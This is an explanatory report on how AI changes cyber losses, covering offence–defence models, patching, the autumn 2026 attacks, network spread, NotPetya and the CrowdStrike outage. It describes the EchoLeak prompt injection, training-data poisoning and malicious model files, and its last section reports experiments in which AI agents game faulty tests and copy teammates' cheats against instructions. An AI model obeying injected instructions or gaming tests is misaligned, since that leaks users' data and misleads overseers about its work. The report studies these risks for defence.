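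## Whether defenders keep pace

Defenders can use more computing power too. A software company can run an AI model over its own code to look for flaws, much as a criminal runs one over a victim's network. More computing power therefore raises expected losses only if attackers benefit more from it than defenders do.

### The offence–defence balance

The offence–defence balance is how much attackers gain from a technology compared with defenders. The idea comes from the study of war, where it described how easily an army could capture territory. One version is a spending ratio, so if a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that spends $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1.

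Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that there is no single offence-defence balance, because it depends on the kind of attack, its aim and who is involved. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several things the phrase can refer to, including the extent of the damage and the difficulty of an attack. These correspond to different terms in the loss formula, so "AI favours defence" is vague until someone specifies the attack and the term.

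Using a fixed ratio also assumes that only relative spending matters. If 3:1 is always enough to win, then $6 million must beat $2 million just as $3 million beats $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop this assumption and ask what happens when both sides spend more. In their example, a wall along half a border does little good because attackers can walk around it, but a wall twice as long leaves no gap. In cases like this, extra spending on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

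### A finite stock of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's developers and users don't know about. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. An attacker puts *A* units of effort into searching for them and the defender puts in *D*, where one unit finds one flaw on average. The number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is, on average,

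zero-days = min(*A*, *N*) × (*N* − min(*D*, *N*)) / *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. For a program with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 25 | 25 | 75% | 18.75 |
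| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 75 | 75 | 25% | 18.75 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

The attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws. Beyond that point, the two sides increasingly find the same flaws, and a flaw that both have found is no use to the attacker because the defender can fix it. The effort the attacker needs also rises steeply when the defender's effort is high. To expect a single zero-day, the attacker needs 1.1 units of effort if the defender puts in 10, 2 units if the defender puts in 50, and 100 units if the defender puts in 99.

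More compute for everyone could therefore help either attackers or defenders, depending on where a program starts in the table. Nobody can determine that starting point directly, because the program's undiscovered flaws can't be counted.

The model makes three assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are independent, nobody adds new flaws, and finding the last flaw is no harder than finding the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern survives reasonable changes to the first and third. Relaxing the first helps defenders. If both sides use similar AI tools and find the same 25 flaws, the attacker has no zero-days instead of 18.75. But the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, and a later RAND study supported him but didn't settle the question. Both works predate the use of AI models for much of the searching.

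The second assumption is the most doubtful, because developers add code all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automated searching has an ambiguous effect in the short run but would decisively favour defenders in the long run, provided they can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

That conclusion doesn't apply to every attack, because some don't rely on a limited number of weak points. In the paper's missile example, each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting its target, so doubling both missiles and interceptors doubles the number of missiles that get through. Phishing may work in a similar way, though Garfinkel and Dafoe leave it for future research. If a filter stops 99% of fraudulent emails, 100 out of 10,000 reach people's inboxes. If the number sent doubles to 20,000, 200 get through, even if the filter's owner has doubled its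 capacity to keep up. Defenders may fare even worse in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

### Finding, fixing and installing

In the model, a flaw stops mattering as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, somebody then has to write a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it.

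Computing power helps a great deal with finding flaws and writing fixes, because many copies of a model can work at once and quickly test whether a program crashes or a fix works. It helps less with installing fixes. An organisation has to know where it runs the software, check that the fix doesn't break anything else, and choose a time to switch systems off. AI can help with the checking, but a hospital still has to wait for a time when it can spare a scanner for maintenance.

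A published fix also gives attackers a clue, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software and see what changed. Counting from the day of publication, an organisation's period of exposure to this kind of attack is

days exposed = days until it installs the fix − days until attackers have a working attack

or zero if the fix goes in first. Suppose attackers need 30 days and the organisation takes 40, so it is exposed for 10. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the organisation improves to 30, it is exposed for 28 days. It has become a quarter faster and is exposed for nearly three times as long.

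The official figures from autumn 2026 mostly concern how many flaws are being fixed. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received patches for more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is good evidence that AI has sped up finding and fixing flaws. It does not show how quickly attackers exploit a flaw or how quickly users install the fix, which together determine how long systems are exposed. Because a single update can carry hundreds of fixes, the work of installing them need not grow as fast as their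 number.

The NCSC evidently thinks organisations install patches too slowly. On 1 December it advised them to patch within hours and to put less of their equipment on the open internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The advice followed a test in which two AI models solved AISI's hardest simulated network, where the testers had planted no flaws.

Organisations could in principle hand more of the work to AI agents. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that AI-enabled attacks would therefore probably grow (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Part of the reason is that mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose agent crashes a server has wasted one attempt, whereas a company whose own agent crashes it has lost a service that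 its customers were using. The NCSC's own post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, is more hopeful and argues that defenders can do much to make use of agents.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In late November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined software originally meant for authorised security testing, most prominently Artex, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The agency believes AI has not made established security practice obsolete, but leaves less room for error for organisations that neglect the basics.

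The NCSC helps victims and examines what attackers leave behind, so its account is fairly strong evidence that more attackers were using AI, but weaker evidence of how many attacks AI caused. The agency gave no figure for the rise, and some of these attackers would presumably have attacked with older tools anyway if Artex had not existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had cautioned that an observed increase in attacks could come from AI or from defenders getting better at noticing them.

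The old weaknesses help explain an apparent conflict in the British statements. In September and early November, officials saw record numbers of fixes but no comparable rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks. If the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, the rise had little to do with the thousands of newly discovered flaws. Attackers could still exploit those flaws later on machines whose owners have not installed the fixes.

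The most striking numbers come from Japan, where businesses report data leaks to the Personal Information Protection Commission. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the commission's counts of unauthorised access. The table adds daily rates and an April–August figure calculated by subtraction.

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
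| Fiscal year 2025 (April 2025 to March 2026) | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reports was already rising before October, when it jumped about fivefold. Some of the jump may come from changes in reporting. The commission's 7 October alert to businesses about large leaks, described by INTERNET Watch (2026), may have prompted companies to check their systems or file reports sooner. Breaches through outsourced services have also surged, according to Nippon.com's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), and one intrusion at a supplier could lead to a separate report from each of its customers. But even if these two effects doubled the number of reports, the underlying rate would still be about two and a half times September's. The totals also leave out financial and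 telecommunications firms.

AI's share of the Japanese increase is less clear. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, while Xinhua's account doesn't mention AI. The totals cover unauthorised access of every kind, so they can show a change in October but not its cause. They are also a poor guide to damage. Xinhua's headline figure of 260 million people is about twice Japan's population because it counts people once for each leak that affected them, and six incidents each exposed more than 10 million people.

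The FBI's warning of 5 December has almost no numbers. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that, according to the bureau, AI-enabled campaigns had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. The bureau did not name the targeted agencies or say who was responsible. A few days earlier, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The two statements show that such attacks reach important targets, but they don't contain enough data to calculate a rate. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), the bureau describes a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks", although people still choose the targets and supervise the tools.

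Artex's developers released the tool as open-source software in July, and attackers were abusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub, where it was hosted, on 8 October. ThreatRoundup reports that a search of internet scans from June to late November found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the takedown. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers rather than attackers, but the figures suggest that removing the original copy did little to stop the tool from spreading.

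The dates fit the view that AI tools contributed to the autumn attacks: a release in July, abuse by August, a rise in Britain from September and a jump in Japan in October. They fit less well with growth in computing power as the immediate cause, because at recent rates the world's stock of AI chips grows by roughly a quarter to a third every three months, too steadily to produce a fivefold jump from one month to the next. Computing power probably mattered earlier, by making capable open models cheap enough for a free tool to use.

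### The case for the defenders

Defenders could have a bad autumn and still do well in the long run, and they have some real advantages. One is that AI companies can let them use new models first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gives selected organisations early access so that they can look for flaws in important software. A head start of a few months helps a lot if the defender keeps working after it ends. In the 100-flaw example, suppose that both sides start with 10 units of effort and the attacker has 9 zero-days. If early access lets the defender reach 60 units while the attacker stays at 10, the attacker has 4 zero-days. If the defender has reached 90 by the time the attacker gets to 60, the attacker has 6, compared with 24 if they had reached 60 together.

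Defenders also benefit from scale, because a flaw in a widely used program exposes everyone who runs it, but one team can write the fix for all of them. That makes the thousand fixes to Linux more valuable than a thousand fixes to software that only one company uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers' more ambitious idea of having AI rewrite large bodies of code to make them more secure.

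*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses the precedent of fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have been better than people at finding certain flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a fuzzer only finds flaws, while an AI agent can go on to break in and steal data. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that attackers had the upper hand for a period in the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites.

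They favour resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. For cybersecurity, this includes paying people who report flaws and using AI to run authorised mock attacks on schools, hospitals and small government agencies. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, and sometimes less damaging, whichever model the attacker uses. Restricting access to powerful models delays attackers by only a few months if open models are that far behind.

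Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. This is one of their starting theses, and they don't compare spending on different defences. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that governments might neglect resilience because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies and industries, whereas a government can restrict a few AI companies by executive action.

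Kapoor and colleagues also expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects on society, which is in some tension with this hope. Installing fixes and replacing old systems are organisational changes, but attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, can do harm without waiting for slow organisational adoption. The bottleneck that delays many of AI's benefits therefore delays defence more than attack. This strengthens the argument for investing in resilience early, but it also makes a few bad years more likely.

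### Who patches last

Defenders' advantages are greatest for large technology companies and for people whose devices update automatically. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines the organisations that lag behind them. These organisations benefit when a big supplier improves its products, but many also run home-made software and custom systems that no supplier will repair. Manufacturers may also have stopped writing fixes for old equipment, leaving its owners with nothing to install. In *Cyber chief*, a news release from November 2026, the NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can now uncover.

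An average can hide this. The earlier example assumed 1,000 attempts a year, a 2% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success. If 800 of those attempts target well-run organisations and succeed 1% of the time, while 200 target poorly defended ones and succeed 6% of the time, there are still 8 + 12 = 20 successes and $10 million in losses. If AI then halves the success rate against the first group, to 0.5%, and raises it by half against the second, to 9%, there are 4 + 18 = 22 successes. The expected loss rises to $11 million, even though four-fifths of the attempts have become half as likely to succeed.

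Attackers can also change their targets. If they aim all 1,000 attempts at the poorly defended group, 90 succeed, and the loss is $45 million at the same damage per success. Small organisations usually have less to steal, and at $100,000 per success the total would be only $9 million. But a small, poorly defended hospital or water company can still cause serious harm to other people when it stops working.

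## How connections between systems spread and enlarge harm

According to the argument about AI, connections like those between a water company and its customers let one successful attack do more harm. But "connectivity" can mean at least three things, which change different parts of the loss formula.

### Ways in, routes and shared suppliers

An organisation's attack surface is all the points at which someone can reach and attack its systems, such as a login page or a supplier's remote-access account. A larger attack surface mainly raises the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose a company has 10 points, and each independently gives an attacker a 0.2% chance of getting in. An attacker who tries them all succeeds with probability 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%, the figure in the earlier example. With 20 points, the probability rises to 3.9% and the expected loss from $10 million a year to about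 $19.6 million. More exposed equipment may also attract more attempts, because attackers scan the internet for it.

After an attack succeeds somewhere, the harm spreads through links such as network connections, shared passwords and deliveries of goods. These links increase the damage each successful attack does.

Common dependence means that many organisations rely on the same supplier or component and can therefore fail together. It increases the damage from a successful attack on the supplier. It can also cause many organisations to fail at once without an attack.

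These conditions need different remedies. A company that runs a thousand public websites on isolated machines has a large attack surface but few links between its systems, so dividing up its network would help little. Dividing up networks also does not protect firms that all install the same faulty program.

AI adds to the attack surface at every stage, from collecting data to operating the finished system. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) covers the parts of an AI system that an attacker might tamper with: the trained model, its data, the software frameworks, the environment it runs in and the hardware.

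Yee-Sobraques (2026), in *The Infinite Surface*, goes further, arguing that AI makes attack surfaces impossible to enumerate. One of her examples is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers demonstrated in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. An attacker could email a user hidden instructions, which the assistant would read and follow, sending out the user's files without the user clicking on anything. The case shows that connecting an assistant to an inbox can make every incoming message a possible attack. But this route was easy to name afterwards, so the case doesn't show that attack surfaces are impossible to enumerate. Yee-Sobraques also advises organisations to map what each AI tool can reach before they deploy it, which they could not do if her claim were true.

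### When an infection spreads

Epidemiologists measure spread by the basic reproduction number, *R*₀, which is the average number of new infections that one case causes when everyone else is still susceptible. The same measure works for a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Suppose every machine has *k* links, an infected machine passes the worm along each link β times a day on average, and staff clean infected machines at a rate of μ a day. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, gives the formula

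*R*₀ = *k* × β / μ

An infection lasts 1/μ days on average, so the spreading rate, λ = β/μ, is the average number of times an infected machine passes the worm along each link before somebody cleans it. The outbreak grows if *R*₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, so the threshold is λ = 1/*k*. In a network of 1,000 machines with four links each, the threshold is 0.25. A worm with a spreading rate of 0.1 has an *R*₀ of 0.4 in this network and soon disappears.

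Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, tested this threshold by simulating networks in which machines averaged six links each, with little variation. The formula predicts a threshold of 0.167, and they measured 0.164 in the simulations.

Most real networks are much less even. An office computer exchanges data with a few others, while a login server deals with nearly all of them. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, worked out what such hubs do to an epidemic, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Immunization of complex networks* gives the threshold in general form:

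threshold = average number of links / average of the squared number of links

If 990 of the same 1,000 machines have three links each and the other 10 have 103 each, the average is still (990 × 3 + 10 × 103) / 1,000 = 4. The average of the squares is (990 × 9 + 10 × 10,609) / 1,000 = 115, so the threshold is 4/115, or about 0.035. That is roughly a seventh of the previous threshold and below the worm's spreading rate of 0.1, so the worm now takes hold.

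The squares appear because hubs are both easy to reach and good at spreading the worm. Only 1% of the machines are hubs, but about 26% of links lead to one. Once infected, a hub passes the worm on about 10 times before somebody cleans it. Average connectivity is therefore a poor guide to risk, and a claim that the world's systems have become "more connected" leaves out how unevenly the links are distributed, which matters most in this model.

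In an infinitely large scale-free network, where a few hub machines have enormous numbers of links, the threshold spreading rate that an infection needs to persist falls to zero. Weak infections can therefore persist, but they don't necessarily reach every machine. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used this result to explain records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Typical strains survived for 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks, but they infected only a tiny fraction of computers. The model reproduces this pattern. In a scale-free network with an average of six links per machine, a spreading rate of 0.05 leaves about 0.25% of machines infected, and a rate of 0.1 leaves about 7%. Both infections would die out if every machine had exactly six links.

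The formula is an approximation and may understate the risk. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, found that when machines can catch an infection repeatedly and the links between them stay fixed, the threshold can vanish in large networks even where the formula gives a positive number. However, an outbreak above the threshold can still die out by chance while only a few machines are infected. The model also describes a worm that follows links indiscriminately, whereas a person or an AI agent who has broken in can look for the hubs.

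Defenders can also take advantage of hubs. To stop the worm with a spreading rate of 0.1, they have to protect about 65% of the uneven network if they pick machines at random. Protecting only the 10 hubs also stops it, because the remaining machines have at most three links each, and a worm needs a spreading rate of at least a third to persist among them. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's simulations of a scale-free network, protecting the best-connected 16% of machines eradicated an infection that random protection barely slowed.

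### NotPetya

The most expensive attack to spread through connected systems so far is NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017. Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021) describe in *NotPetya* how the attackers broke into a small Ukrainian software firm and hid their code in updates to its tax program, M.E.Doc, which about 80% of the country's businesses used. One copy was on a computer in the Odessa office of Maersk, the Danish shipping company.

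NotPetya then moved between machines in two ways. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing, for which Microsoft had already issued a patch, and it took passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others. A patched machine was therefore safe only if no unpatched neighbour held a password for it. In the model's terms, the password theft raised the spreading rate, and patching could not bring it down.

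Within minutes, NotPetya had reached Maersk offices around the world. It paralysed 17 of the company's 76 port terminals, and Maersk had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Its IT staff had already planned and budgeted to divide the network into separate segments, but the work never happened, reportedly because it did not count towards IT executives' bonuses.

Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, measured how far the damage from NotPetya spread beyond the firms it infected. They identified eight large, listed, infected companies outside Ukraine and Russia, and traced their trading partners in a database of almost a million supply relationships. The eight companies reported costs of about $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at Maersk. Their customers lost a further $7.3 billion in profits,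 by a conservative estimate, which brings the total damage to about five times what the infected companies reported.

Crosignani and colleagues found losses among the infected firms' direct customers, but no significant effect on the infected firms' suppliers or on the customers' own customers. Small losses spread over many distant firms would be hard to detect, however. The losses fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers. Many customers relied on cash reserves and bank credit lines to get through, and they maintained investment and employment.

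One of the eight, the advertising group WPP, was well over half Maersk's size by assets but lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully integrated its systems. The comparison fits the idea that fewer internal links mean less damage, but it covers only two companies, and an advertising agency can probably manage without its computers for longer than a container port can.

### A hundred firms and one supplier

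Common dependence can cause many organisations to fail at once, even if they have no links to each other. Suppose that 100 firms each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year and lose $500,000 if they do. If each firm has its own supplier, their failures are independent. If they all rely on one supplier that has a 1% chance of failing, either all of them fail or none do.

| | Separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
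|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss per year | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that 10 or more firms fail | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Loss if all 100 firms fail | $50 million | $50 million |
| Chance that all 100 firms fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1 in 100 |

The loss formula gives only an average, so its result is the same for both arrangements. The difference between them would matter a great deal to an insurer, or to a government that has to cope with the bad year.

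The expected loss rises if failures do more harm when they coincide. When one hospital loses its computers, ambulances can take patients to the next one, unless that hospital has lost its computers too. If each firm's loss doubles to $1 million when all 100 fail together, the shared supplier raises the expected loss to $1 million a year. But a large supplier may be more reliable than 100 small ones. If its annual chance of failure is 0.5%, the expected loss falls back to $500,000 a year.

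Attackers choose their targets, which complicates this comparison. One break-in at the shared supplier could reach 100 victims, raising the damage from a successful attack from $500,000 to as much as $50 million. But a supplier with 100 customers can also spend more on security than any of them could alone, so the net effect depends on whether it does.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of attack. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains how that software crashed millions of machines on 19 July 2024. At 04:09 UTC, the company sent out a small configuration update to help detect new attack techniques. The update contained a faulty file that a bug in the company's checking tool had let through. When the software on customers' machines loaded the file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows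 crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. The update did not affect Macs, Linux machines, or Windows machines that were offline throughout that period. No machine infected another, so protecting hubs or segmenting networks would not have helped.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The harm was out of proportion to this share because many of CrowdStrike's customers were large companies. Fortune (2024) reported that CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 business customers, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the Fortune 500's direct losses, excluding Microsoft's, at $5.4 billion. The average was $44 million per company, ranging from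 $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. The estimate is rough, since Parametrix sells insurance services and produced it within five days.

The effect on hospitals is better documented. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) draws on scans of US hospitals' internet services that were already running to detect ransomware. The scans found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). One of the study's two methods recorded 128 outages that day, against an average of 6 a day in the previous two weeks, so coincidence can explain very little of the disruption. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 were directly related to patient care, including access to health records and fetal monitoring. Most services recovered within six hours. The scans cannot show whether staff worked around the problem or whether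 any patients were harmed.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It sent configuration updates to everyone at once so it could respond quickly to new attacks, but has since promised to stagger those too. If it had sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines first and then paused, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staggering makes the last customers wait longer for protection, and that delay matters more if AI shortens the time attackers need.

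### Shared models, clouds and components

Neither NotPetya nor the CrowdStrike crash came from a failure in an AI model. AI adds new systems for many organisations to depend on, and some of them behave differently from ordinary software.

*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, points out that only a handful of companies build the large general-purpose models on which other products rely. A hospital that buys its transcription, scheduling and billing tools from three vendors can still lose all three at once if the tools send their requests to the same model. The models run in data centres owned by a few cloud companies, so even competing models may share a point of failure.

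Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, a possibility Brundage and colleagues raised in 2018. An attacker could exploit this with a hidden instruction, since one that fools an assistant at one company will probably fool the same assistant everywhere else. Repair may also be slower than it was for CrowdStrike, which withdrew a bad configuration file in little more than an hour. Yee-Sobraques cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data compromised a large model's outputs, and she argues that only a full retraining removes such a fault. A provider could perhaps filter the worst outputs in the meantime.

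AI-written code creates a less visible kind of dependence. ARI cites a figure from GitHub, the code-hosting company, that its Copilot assistant writes an average of 46% of its users' code. It also cites a statement by Microsoft's chief executive that AI writes about 30% of the company's code. If a popular model tends to make a particular mistake, the same flaw could appear in thousands of unrelated programs. Each program's owner would have to find the flaw separately, whereas one team can fix a flaw in a shared component for everyone. The percentages measure how much code comes from a few models, but not how often the same flaw recurs, which one would need to know to judge the danger.

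AI developers share ordinary components too, and attackers have already exploited this. Smith and Ingram describe how, in late 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the main public library of Python software. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a framework for building AI models, and the standard installation tool downloaded the public copy instead. Machines that installed the malicious version sent usernames, system files and the contents of home folders to the attackers.

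Downloaded models can also carry malicious code, because a common file format lets a model run commands when someone loads it. Researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in early 2024, and others were still finding models that used the same trick a year later. These cases show that attackers can spread malicious code this way, but not how many organisations have been harmed by it.

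ARI adds that dependence can be mutual. Data centres need electricity, and power companies increasingly use AI to plan and maintain the grid. This matters less if grid operators can work without the AI tools, and for planning and maintenance they presumably can for a while. ARI has reason to stress these dependencies because it wants the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, but the basic facts about who relies on whom are not much disputed.

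AI agents that exchange messages create links of another sort, since they can influence one another's behaviour.

### What connections do for defenders

Connections also carry patches, warnings and backups, which an isolated machine doesn't receive. The formula for *R*₀ can account for these benefits. If a company doubles its number of links and this lets it clean infected machines twice as fast, *k* and μ both double and *R*₀ stays the same. If cleaning becomes three times as fast, *R*₀ falls and the additional links have made the network safer.

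Maersk's recovery gives some support to both sides. The company had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that decide which users can reach which systems, and kept them synchronised so that any of them could restore the others. NotPetya destroyed all but one, at an office in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected from the network. The connections that kept the servers synchronised had also exposed them to the attack. But the Ghana office's internet link was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria, and a colleague flew it from there to Maersk's IT centre in Britain. Meanwhile, Maersk's staff took bookings through WhatsApp and their Gmail accounts, which still worked because they did not depend on Maersk's network.

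CrowdStrike could withdraw its bad update quickly because it had a direct connection to its customers' machines. The connection was useless for machines that had already crashed, so somebody had to go to each one and repair it by hand.

Cutting connections indiscriminately would be a mistake. The connections that help are those that still work when the main system has failed and that an attack can't also use. A backup that is offline most of the time does well on both counts, and so does a second supplier, as the customers of NotPetya's victims found. A machine can also fetch its own updates without accepting connections from unknown computers, so the NCSC's December advice to patch within hours is compatible with its advice to expose less equipment to the open internet.

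### The outages of November 2026

Within about a week in November 2026, technical failures disrupted services at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. People quickly suspected a common cause, and *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that the outages set off panic buying. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. The failures appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. Microsoft, for instance, partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade.

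Clusters like this can occur by chance. If outages large enough for the national news happen independently and average one a week, the chance that at least one calendar week in a year has five or more is about 17%. If they average one every two weeks, the chance is about 1%. How surprising the November cluster was therefore depends heavily on the normal rate, which few of the people speculating about it would have known. Reported outages also tend to rise after a big one, because journalists and the public start looking for more.

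There is good evidence that the machines in the CrowdStrike crash failed from a common cause. They all ran the same software and had received the same file within the same 78 minutes, and machines that were offline at the time were fine. Nobody has produced comparable evidence of a common cause for November.

The outages could still be loosely connected. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that AI tools are uncovering new flaws and that organisations are racing to patch them, which can itself cause failures. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, considers the outages more worrying because they were not attacks. Hurried patching could raise every organisation's failure rate even if no outage caused another and the organisations shared no supplier. Five outages in a week are too few to settle this, so a test would need to compare how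 often updates caused outages before and after AI sped up the discovery of flaws, over many months and many organisations.

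## What changes when AI agents are connected

An AI agent that opens a malicious document may treat a sentence in it as an instruction and carry it out, whereas a server that only stores the document does nothing with it. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, and the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot allowed one. The danger arises because the same agent reads text that strangers wrote, holds permissions from its owner, uses tools to act on them, and tends to copy examples it comes across, including the work of other agents.

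### The internet, tools and other agents

An internet connection lets an agent read pages that anyone could have written, including attackers. It also lets the agent reach people and systems unrelated to its task, which it could then harm.

An agent's tools and permissions determine how much harm a bad instruction can do. An agent that can read a company's files can leak them only if it can also send data out, for example by email. In the loss formula, permissions mainly affect the damage per success.

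Connected AI agents exchange discoveries, requests and examples of behaviour. An agent can then take more or fewer unauthorised actions depending on what the others are doing, so tests on single agents can badly underestimate the number.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists network effects among seven factors that make groups of AI agents risky. Network effects mean that a small change in the agents, or in the links between them, can greatly change how the whole group behaves. For example, an error can pass from agent to agent, and copies of one model can fail together. The paper also distinguishes three ways a group can go wrong: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude, meaning they cooperate when nobody wants them to. Much of the best evidence on collusion dates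 from 2026.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how readily agents copy one another's rule-breaking. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

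Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the shared file was still empty and held no examples of cheating, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. 30 of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated when theirs did not.

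Agents might copy an accepted cheat because they take the label as permission or because the code shows them how to cheat. Vaid found evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission matters. But a rejected cheat still shows the method. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

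Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially if the system had not yet accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was marked as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled code, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

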